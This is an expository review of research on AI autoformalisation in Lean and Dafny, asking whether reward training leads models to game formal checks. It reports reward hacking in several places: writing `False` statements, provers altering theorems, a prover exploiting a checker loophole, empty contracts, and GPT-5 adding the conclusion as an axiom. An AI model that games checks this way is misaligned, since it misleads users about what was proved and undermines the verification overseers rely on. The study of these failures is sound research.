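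The researchers then trained one version without the judge. Lean accepted all of its statements on ProofNet, but the judge found none of them consistent with the problems. The model had learned to write the same simple statement whatever the problem was. One exercise is to prove that a holomorphic function (a complex function with a derivative at every point of an open set) is constant if its imaginary part is constant. The model returned a theorem with a suitable-looking name whose entire content was `False`, Lean's name for a statement that never holds.

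The model could earn this reward with `False`, which has no proof, because the reward didn't require one. Lean accepts `False` as a well-formed statement as long as `sorry` follows it, so this very short text passed the only remaining check. Under a reward that also required a proof, `False` would earn nothing and `True` would earn 1 every time. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, repeated the experiment with a reward for well-formed statements alone, and their model also learned to write statements with none of the original mathematics.

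Another version kept the judge but not the Lean check, and it learned to copy the ordinary-language problem into its answer. The judge found 74.7 per cent of these answers consistent with the problem, but Lean accepted only 0.3 per cent, and no answer passed both checks.

The direction of both results was predictable. Without the judge, the reward doesn't depend on the original problem, so faithfulness to that problem can't increase it. The experiments are more informative about the size of the effect, because the models abandoned faithfulness rather than becoming slightly careless about it.

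It is harder to say whether any gaming remained when both checks were in place. Huang and colleagues reviewed samples by hand and found 38.8 per cent of the well-formed statements correct, while a language model had passed 50.4 per cent. For a translator that other researchers had trained without this reward, the figures were 25.0 and 37.4 per cent. The language model's pass rate was about 12 percentage points too high in both cases, and Huang and colleagues conclude that they have no evidence of reward hacking. However, this language model was smaller than DeepSeek-V3, the judge used in training, so the comparison might not detect a translator that had learned to exploit DeepSeek-V3's particular weaknesses.

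The quality of the judge did matter in another test. The researchers trained one translator with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and another with the smaller model, then used the smaller model to score both on exercises from 14 textbooks. Of the statements that Lean accepted on a first attempt, about 52 per cent passed as consistent for the translator with the stronger judge and 41 per cent for the other. The second translator did worse even though its own training judge scored it. But Lean accepted more of its statements, so slightly more of them passed in total.

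The paper also includes a typical output of the model trained with both checks, for the same exercise about holomorphic functions. The hypothesis that should express differentiability begins with the claim that every set of complex numbers is open. A set with a single point isn't open, so the hypothesis is false and the theorem is vacuous. The vacuity didn't increase the model's reward, which didn't require a proof, so an ordinary mistake is the most likely explanation. If the reward had required a proof, training could have reinforced the mistake, because it makes the theorem easy to prove.

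Rewards that compare the formal statement with the original text can also fail. *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a method in which a second model translates the Lean code back into English, and the reward measures how closely the result resembles the original problem. In some cases the second model repeated the original problem word for word, so the model that wrote the Lean code received a perfect reward however bad the code was.

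### A prover that rewrites its theorem

In FormaRL the model wrote statements without proofs. In *GAR*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied a prover that received a formal statement and was supposed to prove it as given. Their method trains the prover against a second model, which combines two problems in ordinary language into a harder one. A separate translator puts the new problem into Lean, and the prover receives both versions and writes 16 proofs. While reasoning, the prover may change the formal statement and return a proof of the changed version.

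Wang and colleagues didn't want to forbid the prover from altering statements completely, because provers of this kind have learned to correct their own mistakes and a strict ban might, they feared, damage that ability. They chose a mild penalty, under which a proof of an altered statement earns half the normal reward. The model that writes the problems also earns less if the prover alters many of the statements.

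To test the penalty, they trained a version of Goedel-Prover-V2, an open prover with 8 billion parameters, without either part. Before this training, the prover altered the statement in at least one of its 16 proofs for 43 per cent of the theorems. The share rose to 48 per cent after the first step, then to 60, 72 and 74 per cent after the next three. With the penalty, it stayed near its starting level, below 40 per cent throughout.

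The figure of 74 per cent is the share of theorems altered in at least one of 16 proofs, so the share of proofs containing an alteration could be much lower. If every proof were equally likely to contain an alteration, independently of the others, the observed rise would correspond to an increase from about 3 to 8 per cent of proofs. That rate would still have more than doubled in four steps.

Wang and colleagues describe the prover as simplifying statements, but their measure records only that a statement changed. Some changes may have been corrections. One model produced the problems and another produced the Lean versions, so some of the formal statements were probably wrong, and a prover that could also see the ordinary-language problem might have fixed them. Nobody counted how many changes weakened the theorem, strengthened it, or made it more faithful.

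Given the payoff argument, it is also puzzling that the penalty worked. Even at half the normal reward, the substitute in the earlier example would earn 0.45 on average, nine times what the faithful attempt earns. One possible reason is that the prover trained only on theorems for which between 0 and 50 per cent of its proofs had passed. When a group contains successful proofs of both the original and an altered statement, the penalty makes the proof of the original score higher. Another possible reason is that the composing model learned to avoid problems that were likely to be altered. The experiment removed both parts of the penalty together, so it can't separate these explanations.

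### A loophole in a large training run

A similar problem arose by accident in a much larger system. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company Meituan, describes a 560-billion-parameter model that translates problems into Lean and proves theorems. The share of successful attempts on the training problems surged around step 80 of reinforcement learning. The team traced the surge to the checks that decided whether a proof counted.

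Those checks followed an existing open-source pipeline and required that Lean accept the file and that the target theorem still match the given one. But the model could edit the rest of the file, including material that affects how Lean interprets the theorem, and it learned to get invalid proofs accepted this way. The team then wrote a stricter checker that examines the structure of the whole file, and resumed training from step 80.

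To see what had changed, the team asked a version of the model that had exploited the loophole (from step 100) and a version trained after the repair (from step 96) to prove 1,024 training problems. The table gives the number of proofs that survived as the team added each check:

| Checks applied | Exploiting model | Model after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
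| Target theorem also matches | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Whole file also passes inspection | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The exploiting model had a nearly perfect score on the old checks, but 713 of its 999 accepted proofs (71 per cent) failed the full inspection. The repaired model scored lower on the old checks but produced many more valid proofs. It had trained under the repaired reward for only 16 steps, and 203 of the 702 proofs that passed the old checks still failed the full inspection.

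This is more telling than the experiments with a deliberately incomplete reward, because the developers believed they had protected the theorem and the model got around the protection within about a hundred steps. However, not every invalid proof in this run was a proof of a different theorem. The report groups changes to a statement's meaning with other devices, such as axioms the model added, and doesn't give separate numbers. The run therefore shows that the model found a gap in the checker during training, but not how often it used the gap to replace the theorem.

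The team found the loophole because the success rate rose so abruptly that somebody looked into it, which raises some concern about other runs. A smaller loophole that raised the rate by a few points over several hundred steps would look much like ordinary progress. Other developers who relied on the same open-source checks could have had the same problem without noticing it.

The report is less informative about the model's translations from ordinary language. When the model could use feedback from its tools, it produced an acceptable formal statement within eight attempts for 97 to 100 per cent of the problems in seven benchmarks. A statement counted as acceptable if Lean accepted it as well formed and a language model judged it consistent with the original. The team had used the same two checks to select the model's training data, so the model could have earned these scores either by learning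 to write faithful statements or by learning to satisfy that particular language model.

### Contracts and empty specifications

Software verification is a close parallel. A programmer writes a contract that describes what a program must do, and a tool checks that the program satisfies it. The contract corresponds to the formal statement, and the program to the proof. A contract can be too weak for the same reasons a formal statement can.

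Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each task contained a description in ordinary language, a formal contract and an empty program for the model to fill in. A program earned a reward of 1 if the verifier accepted it and 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification. If the model changed the contract or switched off the verifier, it earned nothing.

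The average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at its best. Allowing for the partial credit, the verifier must have accepted between 53 and 58 per cent of the programs at that point. Tan looked at the five held-out tasks for which the training software had logged the model's answers, and found that the model often did very little work. In a task about packing cowbells, the contract required only that the result be at least zero, and the model returned 0. In another, about the remaining area of a farm, the model called a helper function in the task file that already computed the answer.

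The farm program avoids the intended exercise but returns the right answer, so a user who wanted the area would have no complaint. The cowbell program meets its contract but is useless. It resembles a valid proof of a misformalised theorem, except that the model didn't write the misformalisation. Whoever prepared the data set wrote too weak a contract, and the model learned in training to exploit it.

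Tan calls this specification hacking, and the answers to the five tasks support that diagnosis for those tasks, but they don't show how much of the overall gain came from weak contracts. A second experiment gives some indication. Tan asked a language model to rate the 2,334 tasks in a larger Dafny collection and kept 1,149, removing trivial problems and those whose contracts were unfaithful or gave away the answer. In a new training run, the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to only 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end. The missing loopholes can't account for all of the lower reward, because the new tasks also came from more sources and were deliberately harder, and the model had to write its answers in a different format.

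In the reverse task, the program already exists and the model writes the contract. This is closer to autoformalisation, because the model controls what the verifier checks. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, point out that a contract that guarantees nothing, written `ensures true` in Dafny, is correct for every program, so the verifier accepts it just as it accepts an accurate contract.

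Their reward gives the model 0.05 for a readable answer, another 0.15 if the answer compiles, and another 0.30 if it passes verification. For the last 0.50, the researchers pair inputs with outputs that the program can't produce, and the model receives a share equal to the fraction of these false outputs that its contract rejects. For example, an accurate contract for a program that finds the largest number in a list should reject the claim that the largest number in 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 is 100.

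Without a further rule, even this reward would favour empty contracts. An empty contract rejects no false outputs but is certain to pass verification, so it would earn 0.50. A serious contract that compiles but fails verification earns only 0.20, while a perfect one earns 1. Serious attempts would therefore beat the empty contract on average only if more than 37.5 per cent of them passed verification, even if all that passed were perfect. On the main test set, the best model the researchers trained passed verification on 10.4 per cent of single attempts. The researchers expected that training might drift towards empty contracts, and they prevented this by giving them no reward.

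They present this as a reason for the rule but don't report a run without it. They did train a smaller model without the test-based part of the reward, apparently with the ban on empty contracts still in force. Its contracts rejected 19.1 per cent of the false outputs, compared with 17.8 per cent before reinforcement learning and 22.2 per cent with the full method. Rewarding acceptance by the verifier therefore didn't make the contracts weaker, which counts against the simplest version of the payoff argument. The remaining pressure towards weak statements may be small once the emptiest answers earn nothing, or other benefits of training may outweigh it.

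When the researchers removed the reward for verification and kept the one for rejecting false outputs, the share of rejected outputs rose to 29.4 per cent, but fewer contracts passed verification than before training. As in FormaRL, each check prevented a failure that the other allowed.

### From known gaps to leading models

The experiments are convincing evidence that training can exploit a gap in a reward within a few steps or a few hundred. They don't measure how often this happens in the models people use. Several of the largest effects come from rewards that researchers deliberately left incomplete to show that a component was necessary. Developers now generally know about these gaps. *ReForm* (2025), for example, rewards a translation only if Lean accepts it and a language model finds it consistent with the original. *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains models to write program specifications,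 doesn't count tests that leave the specification untested, and it treats `sorry` and added axioms as ways of evading the checks. Rates measured under a deliberately weak reward are poor estimates of the rates under rewards like these.

A prover trained like AlphaProof, on statements that it can't change, gains nothing from preferring easy translations. But a pipeline can still favour unfaithful statements even if the models don't change. LongCat-Flash-Prover's developers kept several translations of each problem that had passed the checks, and gave the prover different ones in turn to increase the chance of finding a proof. Suppose that 20 per cent of the translations that pass are easy substitutes, and that the prover proves 90 per cent of the substitutes and 5 per cent of the faithful statements, as before. For every hundred translations, it would prove 18 substitutes and 4 faithful statements,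 so about 82 per cent of the finished proofs would be of the wrong theorem. If the developers then train on the finished proofs, and the training data include the translations, the translator may learn from this skewed sample.

Finished formalisations are poor evidence about the effects of training. A large share of weak statements among completed proofs could mean that the reward taught the system to weaken theorems. It could equally mean that the system makes errors that strengthen theorems as well as errors that weaken them, as models without such training also do, and that the prover finished only the statements that were easy to prove. Both explanations predict that most surviving errors will weaken the theorem, and that the problem will be worst on hard theorems.

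The two explanations differ about what happens before anyone tries to prove the statements. If the reward is responsible, a system's translations should become weaker as training proceeds, and changing the reward should alter the trend. GAR comes closest to measuring this. It followed one prover over four steps, with and without a penalty, but counted all alterations alike. A laboratory could test a leading model by saving copies at several points in training and having each translate the same set of problems. Mathematicians who didn't know which copy wrote each statement could then classify the statements as faithful, weaker, stronger or incomparable, before a prover discarded any.

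## The case that unfaithful translations are mostly ordinary errors

People also mistranslate mathematics when nothing rewards them for an easier theorem. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems from a leading journal that people formalised and then reviewed by hand. The team later had AI models search the files for misformalisations, and the models found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven other cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, that the theorem needs to be true. By October 2026, the Formal Conjectures collection contained 3,604 statements and had merged 511 corrections of misformalisations.

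Language models have done worse than specialists. For *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) compiled 3,752 model translations and labelled each by hand. Only 1,142 (30 per cent) meant the same as the original. If specialists get one statement in five wrong after a review, a model's mistranslation hardly needs a special explanation.

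Many of the models' errors also produce code that doesn't compile, which would be of little use to a translator looking for easy theorems. Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, reworded theorems without changing their meaning, for instance by replacing "if ... then" with "whenever", and had seven models formalise both versions. The two translations were provably equivalent in only 19 to 56 per cent of cases, mostly because Lean rejected at least one of them as malformed. On undergraduate exercises, between a third and a half of the four OpenAI models' failures came from names that don't exist in Mathlib, such as `SimpleGroup` for `IsSimpleGroup`. When Lean accepted both versions, they were usually almost identical, though this doesn't show that either was faithful, since a model can make the same mistake twice.

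### The direction of errors

If a system mistranslates because proving easier theorems earns more reward, its errors should tend to produce statements it can prove. Errors from lack of skill should show no such tendency, and many should make the statement false, so that the system can't prove it.

An unskilled translator won't necessarily produce false theorems and easier theorems in equal numbers, however. A forgetful one will drop both hypotheses and parts of conclusions, and the mix depends on which it drops more often. A lopsided mix is therefore weak evidence by itself. A more informative test compares the same translator's errors when it needs a proof and when it doesn't.

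How researchers choose their sample can also decide the result. In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined 314 statements that a system had proved to check answers to maths problems. About 23 per cent were identities of the form X = X. Another third were true but usually beside the point, such as "there is a number n with n > 125 and n = 129" for a problem whose answer is 129. From 45 examples checked by one annotator, they estimate that 43 per cent of the proved statements were faithful. Because the sample contained only proved statements, it excluded any error that had prevented a proof.

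*MathlibLemma* (2026) has the opposite bias. Its researchers had a language model write lemmas missing from Mathlib, then studied 31 that human experts had been unable to prove. Five were false as stated. Common faults among the rest were missing conditions, such as non-emptiness, continuity or integrability. Nearly all of these errors hindered a proof, because the researchers looked only at lemmas that nobody had proved. A fair test has to classify statements before anyone tries to prove them.

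### ProofNet

ProofNet, the benchmark of undergraduate exercises, comes closer to such a sample, because its developers released the formal statements without proofs. *Ground False*, an audit of 367 of these statements, found that 104 (28 per cent) were mathematically false. Another 100 (27 per cent) were not false but differed in meaning from the exercise. The remaining 163, fewer than half, were faithful.

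The original exercises ask for proofs of true theorems, apart from occasional textbook mistakes. So at least 104 of the 204 errors, just over half, made a proof impossible. The other 100 could include statements that are too weak, correct generalisations, and true theorems about something else.

It is less certain who made these errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe ProofNet's developers choosing how to encode a definition, which suggests that people wrote the statements. But when Poiroux and Rute (2024) discussed the benchmark on the Lean community's chat forum, Rute asked whether its developers had deliberately translated it by machine, in which case such errors would be inevitable. Whether people or an early language model wrote the statements, nobody had to supply a proof with them, so an easier theorem brought no advantage. The errors therefore show how often translation fails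 even without an incentive to make theorems easier.

A prover's filtering can also distort an audit of finished proofs. A perfect prover that worked through all 367 statements would finish 263 proofs, of which 100, or 38 per cent, would be of unfaithful statements. An auditor who saw only those proofs might suspect that the translator had learned to substitute provable theorems, even though it had not.

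The same auditors released a corrected version of ProofNet, called ProofNet-Verified, and applied their method to six other benchmarks. The method combines provability checks in Lean, a language model as judge and human review. The share of unfaithful statements ranged from 4.8 to 60 per cent across these benchmarks, and the auditors attribute most of this variation to how each benchmark's curators worked. An error rate of a quarter or even a half is therefore not evidence of gaming without a baseline to compare it with, although the training experiments indicate that rewarding proofs can make translations less faithful.

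### Logic problems with an easy way out

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) made such a comparison. They introduced the term "formalisation gaming" and defined it by outcome, so a mistranslation that blocks the proof doesn't count.

The study used 303 elementary logic problems, 203 from a collection called FOLIO and 100 from another called Multi-LogiEval. Each problem gives premises and a conclusion in English, and the solver must say whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain given the premises. In the worked example shown to the models, the premises are that the cat is blue and that anyone blue is nice, and the conclusion is that the cat is nice. The model writes each premise as a Lean axiom and the conclusion as a theorem, then tries to prove the theorem or its negation.

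This format makes cheating unusually easy. No library restricts what the model may write, so it could state the conclusion as another axiom. `#print axioms` wouldn't expose this directly, because a legitimate solution also consists largely of axioms.

Kim and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, running every problem three times. If Lean rejected an answer, the model saw the error messages and could try again, for up to three attempts in all. In three of the conditions, the model wrote the translation and the proof together:

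- **Baseline.** The model chose its own answer, after seeing one worked example each of true, false and uncertain.
- **Directed.** The prompt named an answer, and the model had to prove it or report failure. Each problem ran twice, once with "true" as the target and once with "false".
- **Nudged.** This was the same as the directed condition, with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough to prove the conclusion. The prompt also left out the example of a model reporting failure.

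In the baseline, both models were right in 94 to 98 per cent of the cases where they answered true or false, and they answered "uncertain" in 27 to 43 per cent of all cases. In the other two conditions, directed and nudged, they reported failure in 40 to 76 per cent of cases. For FOLIO, we can calculate the ideal failure rates. The conclusion is true in 72 of the 203 problems, so a model with perfect judgement and no inclination to cheat would fail to prove "true" in 64.5 per cent of them. GPT-5 failed in 65.7 per cent when directed and 61.7 per cent when nudged. For "false", the ideal is 69.5 per cent, and GPT-5 failed in 72.2 and 67.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1's rates were within about a percentage point of GPT-5's. Nudging therefore moved both models from slightly above the ideal failure rate to slightly below it.

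Kim and colleagues then asked another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to classify 124 cases in which Lean had accepted the model's work but the answer was wrong. It judged the translation faithful in 95 of them, or 77 per cent:

| Condition | Faithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 31 | 4 | 11% |
| Directed | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| Nudged | 32 | 17 | 35% |

The unfaithful share was 34.7 per cent when the models were nudged and 16.0 per cent in the other two conditions combined. The number of unfaithful translations rose from 4 to 8 in the directed condition, but that condition ran every problem twice, which is enough to explain the rise. The number rose again to 17 in the nudged condition, which had the same number of attempts as the directed one. This second rise suggests that a hint to translate loosely leads to looser translations, although the numbers are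 small and the same problems recur. The most common fault, found in 11 of the 29 unfaithful translations, was an added piece of general knowledge. Only two stated the conclusion as an axiom.

The figure of 77 per cent is odd, because if a translation is faithful and Lean accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the premises and the answer should be right. A faithful translation can still lead to a wrong answer if the collection's own answer is wrong, the premises contradict each other, the English allows two readings, or the model's final answer doesn't match its proof. Otherwise, the judge must have overlooked a mistranslation.

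Some of the problems were defective. One set of FOLIO premises states that James works in the lab and that he doesn't, so anything can be proved from a faithful translation. Another states that Beijing is in northern China, yet FOLIO gives "uncertain" as the answer to whether it is in the south. Kim and colleagues identified eight such problems. But they also checked 50 of the flagged cases by hand and found six errors that the judge had missed and some faithful translations that it had rejected, so some of the 95 probably weren't faithful. They also count 290 wrong answers over the three runs and don't explain how 124 of them came to be classified.

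A second check doesn't depend on the official answers. In the directed and nudged conditions, a model that proves both "true" and "false" for the same problem must have mistranslated at least once, unless the premises contradict each other. With the eight defective problems excluded, this never happened on FOLIO in the directed condition, and in the nudged condition it happened on four problems, all with GPT-5. It was more common on Multi-LogiEval, where it happened on 3 to 11 of the 100 problems, depending on the model and condition. However, many of these cases came from ambiguous questions or from a model proving the negation of what it was supposed to prove.

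### Translation first, proof second

In the fourth condition, Kim and colleagues split the work into two steps. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof. It then received this file back with instructions to replace `sorry` with a proof and leave the axioms and theorem unchanged. One might expect this to reduce gaming, because the model finishes the translation before starting the proof.

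GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of its 909 runs, or 12 per cent. The judge classified 105 of these cases, excluding two from defective problems. In 59, GPT-5 had added the conclusion itself as an axiom. In 17 it had added general knowledge, in 13 something with no basis, and in 12 an axiom that contradicted the others and so made any statement provable. DeepSeek-R1 altered the axioms only twice.

GPT-5's added axioms are the strongest sign of gaming in the study, and they don't look like ordinary errors. GPT-5 added axioms on 88 problems, and on 73 of these it did so in some runs but not in others. The runs with added axioms took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for the others. GPT-5 apparently tried an honest proof first and added an axiom after Lean rejected it. An error that appears when a proof fails and supplies exactly what the proof lacked is clearly biased towards provability.

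However, the design left the model little room to answer honestly. The first stage translates the conclusion as given, even if it doesn't follow from the premises. In 131 of the 203 FOLIO problems it doesn't, so nobody could replace `sorry` with a valid proof without changing something. The baseline prompt included an example that ended in "uncertain" with no proof. The second stage still permitted "uncertain", but its only example showed a successful proof. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the design may have induced some of the unfaithfulness. The comparison therefore shows what GPT-5 tended to do when told to give a proof where none existed, but it can't show that separating translation from proof makes models cheat.

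DeepSeek-R1 kept its axioms unchanged but still gave many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues trace these errors to premises it mistranslated in the first stage. Comparing the two files reveals an added axiom but not a mistranslation present from the beginning.

Case 177, from FOLIO, shows both patterns. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo. The conclusion is that the United States won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games, and the official answer is "true". To reach that answer, a reader needs an unstated rule: if a country won the most medals in the place where an event was held, it won the most medals at that event. The rule isn't strictly valid, because Tokyo had also hosted the Games in 1964, but most people would supply it without noticing.

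DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning included the remark that treating the premise as a claim about the event "would make the theorem trivial", but the model chose that reading anyway. The premise and the theorem became the same Lean sentence, so the proof took one step, and the model answered "true". GPT-5 kept the place and the event separate, as the wording does, but then couldn't derive the conclusion. In the second stage, it added the conclusion itself as an axiom instead of adding the missing rule. Lean accepted the proof, but GPT-5 still answered "uncertain".

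If faithfulness is the aim, the scoring rewards the wrong model here. DeepSeek-R1 gets credit for a correct answer that rests on a changed premise, which the judge didn't notice. GPT-5 translated faithfully and gave an honest verdict, but its answer counts as wrong and its file contains the crudest form of cheating. It is hard to say that either model deceived anyone. GPT-5 disowned the proof in its final answer. DeepSeek-R1's reading is close to what the problem's author must have meant, since the official answer depends on it. DeepSeek-R1's remark about triviality shows that it foresaw the effect of its choice, but not that it chose for that reason.

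### Could gaming have gone unnoticed?

One objection to the main result is that successful gaming would look the same as no gaming. The study looks for wrong answers, proofs in both directions and altered axioms. A model that distorts a premise but still reaches the official answer triggers none of these checks, as in Case 177. The judge can miss a distortion even when the answer is wrong. In Case 41, the conclusion concerned a design by Max, and DeepSeek-R1 translated "by" with a predicate meaning that Max adores the design. In its reasoning, the model acknowledged the substitution and concluded that the answer was uncertain, but it then answered "true". The official answer was "false", and the judge found nothing wrong with the translation.

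This reply is weaker for the 69 FOLIO problems whose official answer is "uncertain". That answer means that neither the conclusion nor its negation follows from the premises, so no faithful translation can lead to a valid proof of either. If a model proves one, either its translation is unfaithful or the official answer is wrong, whether or not the judge can spot the distortion. The table shows how often each model gave a definite answer to these problems in work that Lean accepted, as a percentage of all runs on them, including the few in which Lean never accepted the code.

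| Condition | Runs per model | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 207 | 13 (6%) | 12 (6%) |
| Directed | 414 | 22 (5%) | 20 (5%) |
| Nudged | 414 | 36 (9%) | 22 (5%) |
| Two-stage | 207 | 90 (43%) | 55 (27%) |

When the models wrote translation and proof together, they gave a definite answer in 5 to 9 per cent of runs. Errors in FOLIO caused some of these answers, so the rate of gaming on these problems was probably lower. If the models had a strong tendency to mistranslate for the sake of a proof, it would have shown up here, but it didn't, even when the prompt asked for a particular answer. Both models' rates were several times higher in the two-stage setup, so the low rates elsewhere weren't because the models couldn't produce such proofs.

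The evidence is weaker for problems that do have an honest proof. A model could reach the official answer through an unfaithful translation, and only a careful reader would notice. It would gain little, though, because the honest proofs in these collections are short, and the incentive to substitute an easier theorem is strongest when the original is hard. Kim and colleagues show that two models rarely gamed easy problems when they had an acceptable way to give up. They didn't test a model that had spent hours on a hard theorem. They also tested only finished models, so their results don't show what models would learn from further training on accepted proofs.

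### Newer models and false inputs

Both models date from 2025, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models. Two studies from 2026 test related predictions, but their results support different conclusions.

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) took 12,784 correct steps from solutions to maths problems and used GPT-5.2 to introduce a subtle mistake into each. Eight systems then translated both versions, and a separate prover tried to prove or refute every result. A faithful translation of a correct step is provable, and a faithful translation of a wrong step is refutable. An unskilled translator is likely to spoil some correct steps but only occasionally turn a wrong step into a true statement. A translator biased towards provable statements is likely to turn wrong steps into true statements far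 more often.

The four specialised translators, small models trained for this task, rarely turned a correct step into a refutable statement but often turned a wrong step into a provable one. On the three harder of the four problem sets, Goedel handled correct steps best and was also the most likely to repair wrong ones. In one example, x is a real number with 3ˣ = 5, and the step wrongly concludes that 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The translator Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem became vacuous and the false conclusion provable. When Kimina translated the correct version, it declared x to be real.

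Some errors were in the other direction and made the formal statement false. A translator called Herald dropped the condition that a, b and c are the roots of a certain cubic equation and kept only abc = 1. The claim that a³ + b³ + c³ = 3 then fails when a, b and c are 1, −1 and −1.

The four general-purpose models, among them Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, repaired false inputs much less often. But their prompt included an instruction not to correct mistakes and examples of false statements translated as they stood, so it may explain some of the difference. These models also made errors. GPT-5.2 translated a false claim that a line segment has length 12 as 12 = 12. Claude Opus 4.7 stated a false equation as both a hypothesis and the conclusion.

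Cornish and colleagues suggest that the specialised translators repair mistakes as a side effect of training aimed at correct Lean proofs. That would fit the reward explanation, but a simpler account is also possible. Nearly every theorem in a textbook or benchmark is true, so a model that has learned to translate from such material has also learned that the result should be true. Given 2 × 54 = 118, it may write 108 because that makes the statement true. Its errors would tend to make statements provable even if no reward had ever depended on a proof. The direction of errors can therefore be evidence against pure carelessness, but it can't by itself show that a reward caused them.

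The other study, *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found no tendency to favour provable statements. Three open translators formalised competition problems twice, once with the correct answer written into the statement and once with a wrong one. A faithful statement with a wrong answer is false and cannot be proved, so a translator that favours provable statements should produce unfaithful ones more often when given a wrong answer.

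Each problem has only one answer, so a Lean statement that can be proved with two different answers is unfaithful. Lin and colleagues searched for such statements by replacing the answer in each one with other values. For example, a problem asks how many children share 12 candies if each gets 4. One translator left out the 4 and required only that the answer divide 12, so both 3 and 6 could be proved. The method flagged 5.4 per cent of the statements, with no clear difference between those built from correct answers and those built from wrong ones. In a separate run, it flagged 1.8 per cent of the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had translated.

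These percentages are minimum rates, because a statement can be unfaithful and still allow only one answer. The method is also poorly suited to finding the behaviour that Cornish and colleagues observed. If a translator quietly replaces the wrong answer with the right one, the resulting statement may allow exactly one value and so pass the test. The result does count against a cruder kind of gaming, in which a translator loosens a problem until even a wrong answer becomes provable. The three translators loosened some problems, but they did so about as often when given a correct answer as when given a wrong one.

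## The case that the question itself was badly stated

The original text, which the comparisons so far have treated as the standard, is sometimes itself at fault. Mathematicians writing a question for colleagues leave out conditions that the colleagues will supply, and occasionally forget one that nobody could guess. A system that answers the question as written may then return a correct proof of a result nobody wanted. On this view, many "correct but irrelevant" results arise because the question left out a condition. The formal statement is still a misformalisation, but translating the words more carefully would not have prevented it.

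Most of the documented cases involve questions posed by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician who scattered them through more than 1,500 papers. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched the website Erdős Problems to collect these questions, and by early 2026 it listed 1,179. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the label "open" on this site means only, roughly, that at least one professional mathematician has looked for a published solution online and failed to find one. The problems are popular with developers of AI provers, partly because many of them need only concepts that Mathlib already contains. Erdős's problems account for 3,424 of the 7,559 statements in *Formal Conjectures*.

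### Problem 124: two versions of one conjecture

The question starts with several different whole numbers d, all at least 3, such that the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Each number has its own list of powers, and the question is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of powers from these lists, using each entry at most once.

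The answer depends on where the lists start. In *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers*, Burr, Erdős and colleagues (1996) posed the harder version, in which the lists may start at d¹ or any later power and the chosen numbers must have no common factor. They proved it for 3, 4 and 7. In 1997 Erdős asked the question again in two collections of problems, but he omitted the condition on common factors and left it unclear whether the lists could include d⁰, which is 1.

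Without that condition, the conjecture is false if the lists start at d¹. The numbers 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 satisfy the requirement on fractions, but their powers from d¹ onwards are all multiples of 3, and so are the sums. A reader who assumes that Erdős wrote a plausible conjecture will therefore let the lists start at 1, which makes the conjecture easy.

The proof merges the lists into one sorted list, with a separate 1 for each d. Suppose that the entries used so far add up to S, and that every whole number up to S is a sum of some of them. If the next entry, a, is at most S + 1, then including it gives every whole number up to S + a. In fact, a is always at most S + 1. For each d, the entries used so far are 1, d, d² and so on, up to the last power before some dᵐ that is at least a. They add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (a − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these bounds over all the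 chosen numbers, and using the condition on the fractions, gives S ≥ a − 1. So every positive whole number is a sum of the required kind.

If the lists start at d¹, each one contributes 1 less to S, and the bound falls short by as much as the number of lists. Gaps can then appear. For example, the powers of 3, 4 and 7 without the 1s begin 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and no selection of them adds up to 5, 6 or 15. The short argument doesn't help show that the gaps eventually stop.

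On 30 November 2025, news spread that Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, had solved Problem 124. Within the hour, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for somebody to confirm that the formal statement was right, in Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat forum. Bloom replied that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked in at least one source, but that this was the easier of two versions and about as hard as a competition problem. He thought Erdős might have meant the harder version in 1997 and miswritten it, though he called this pure speculation. There was also weak evidence against it, since the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, and its authors may have overlooked it.

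According to *Formal Conjectures*, the collection's Lean statement had a separate fault, an unintended extra hypothesis that initially made it weaker than the version Erdős published in 1997. Aristotle's proof didn't use this hypothesis, so it also proves the statement without the hypothesis. The translation error therefore had no effect on the result, but the 1997 wording determined which of the two conjectures Aristotle proved. The collection's current file, documented in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, has separate theorems for lists that start at 1 and lists that start later, and credits Aristotle with the first.

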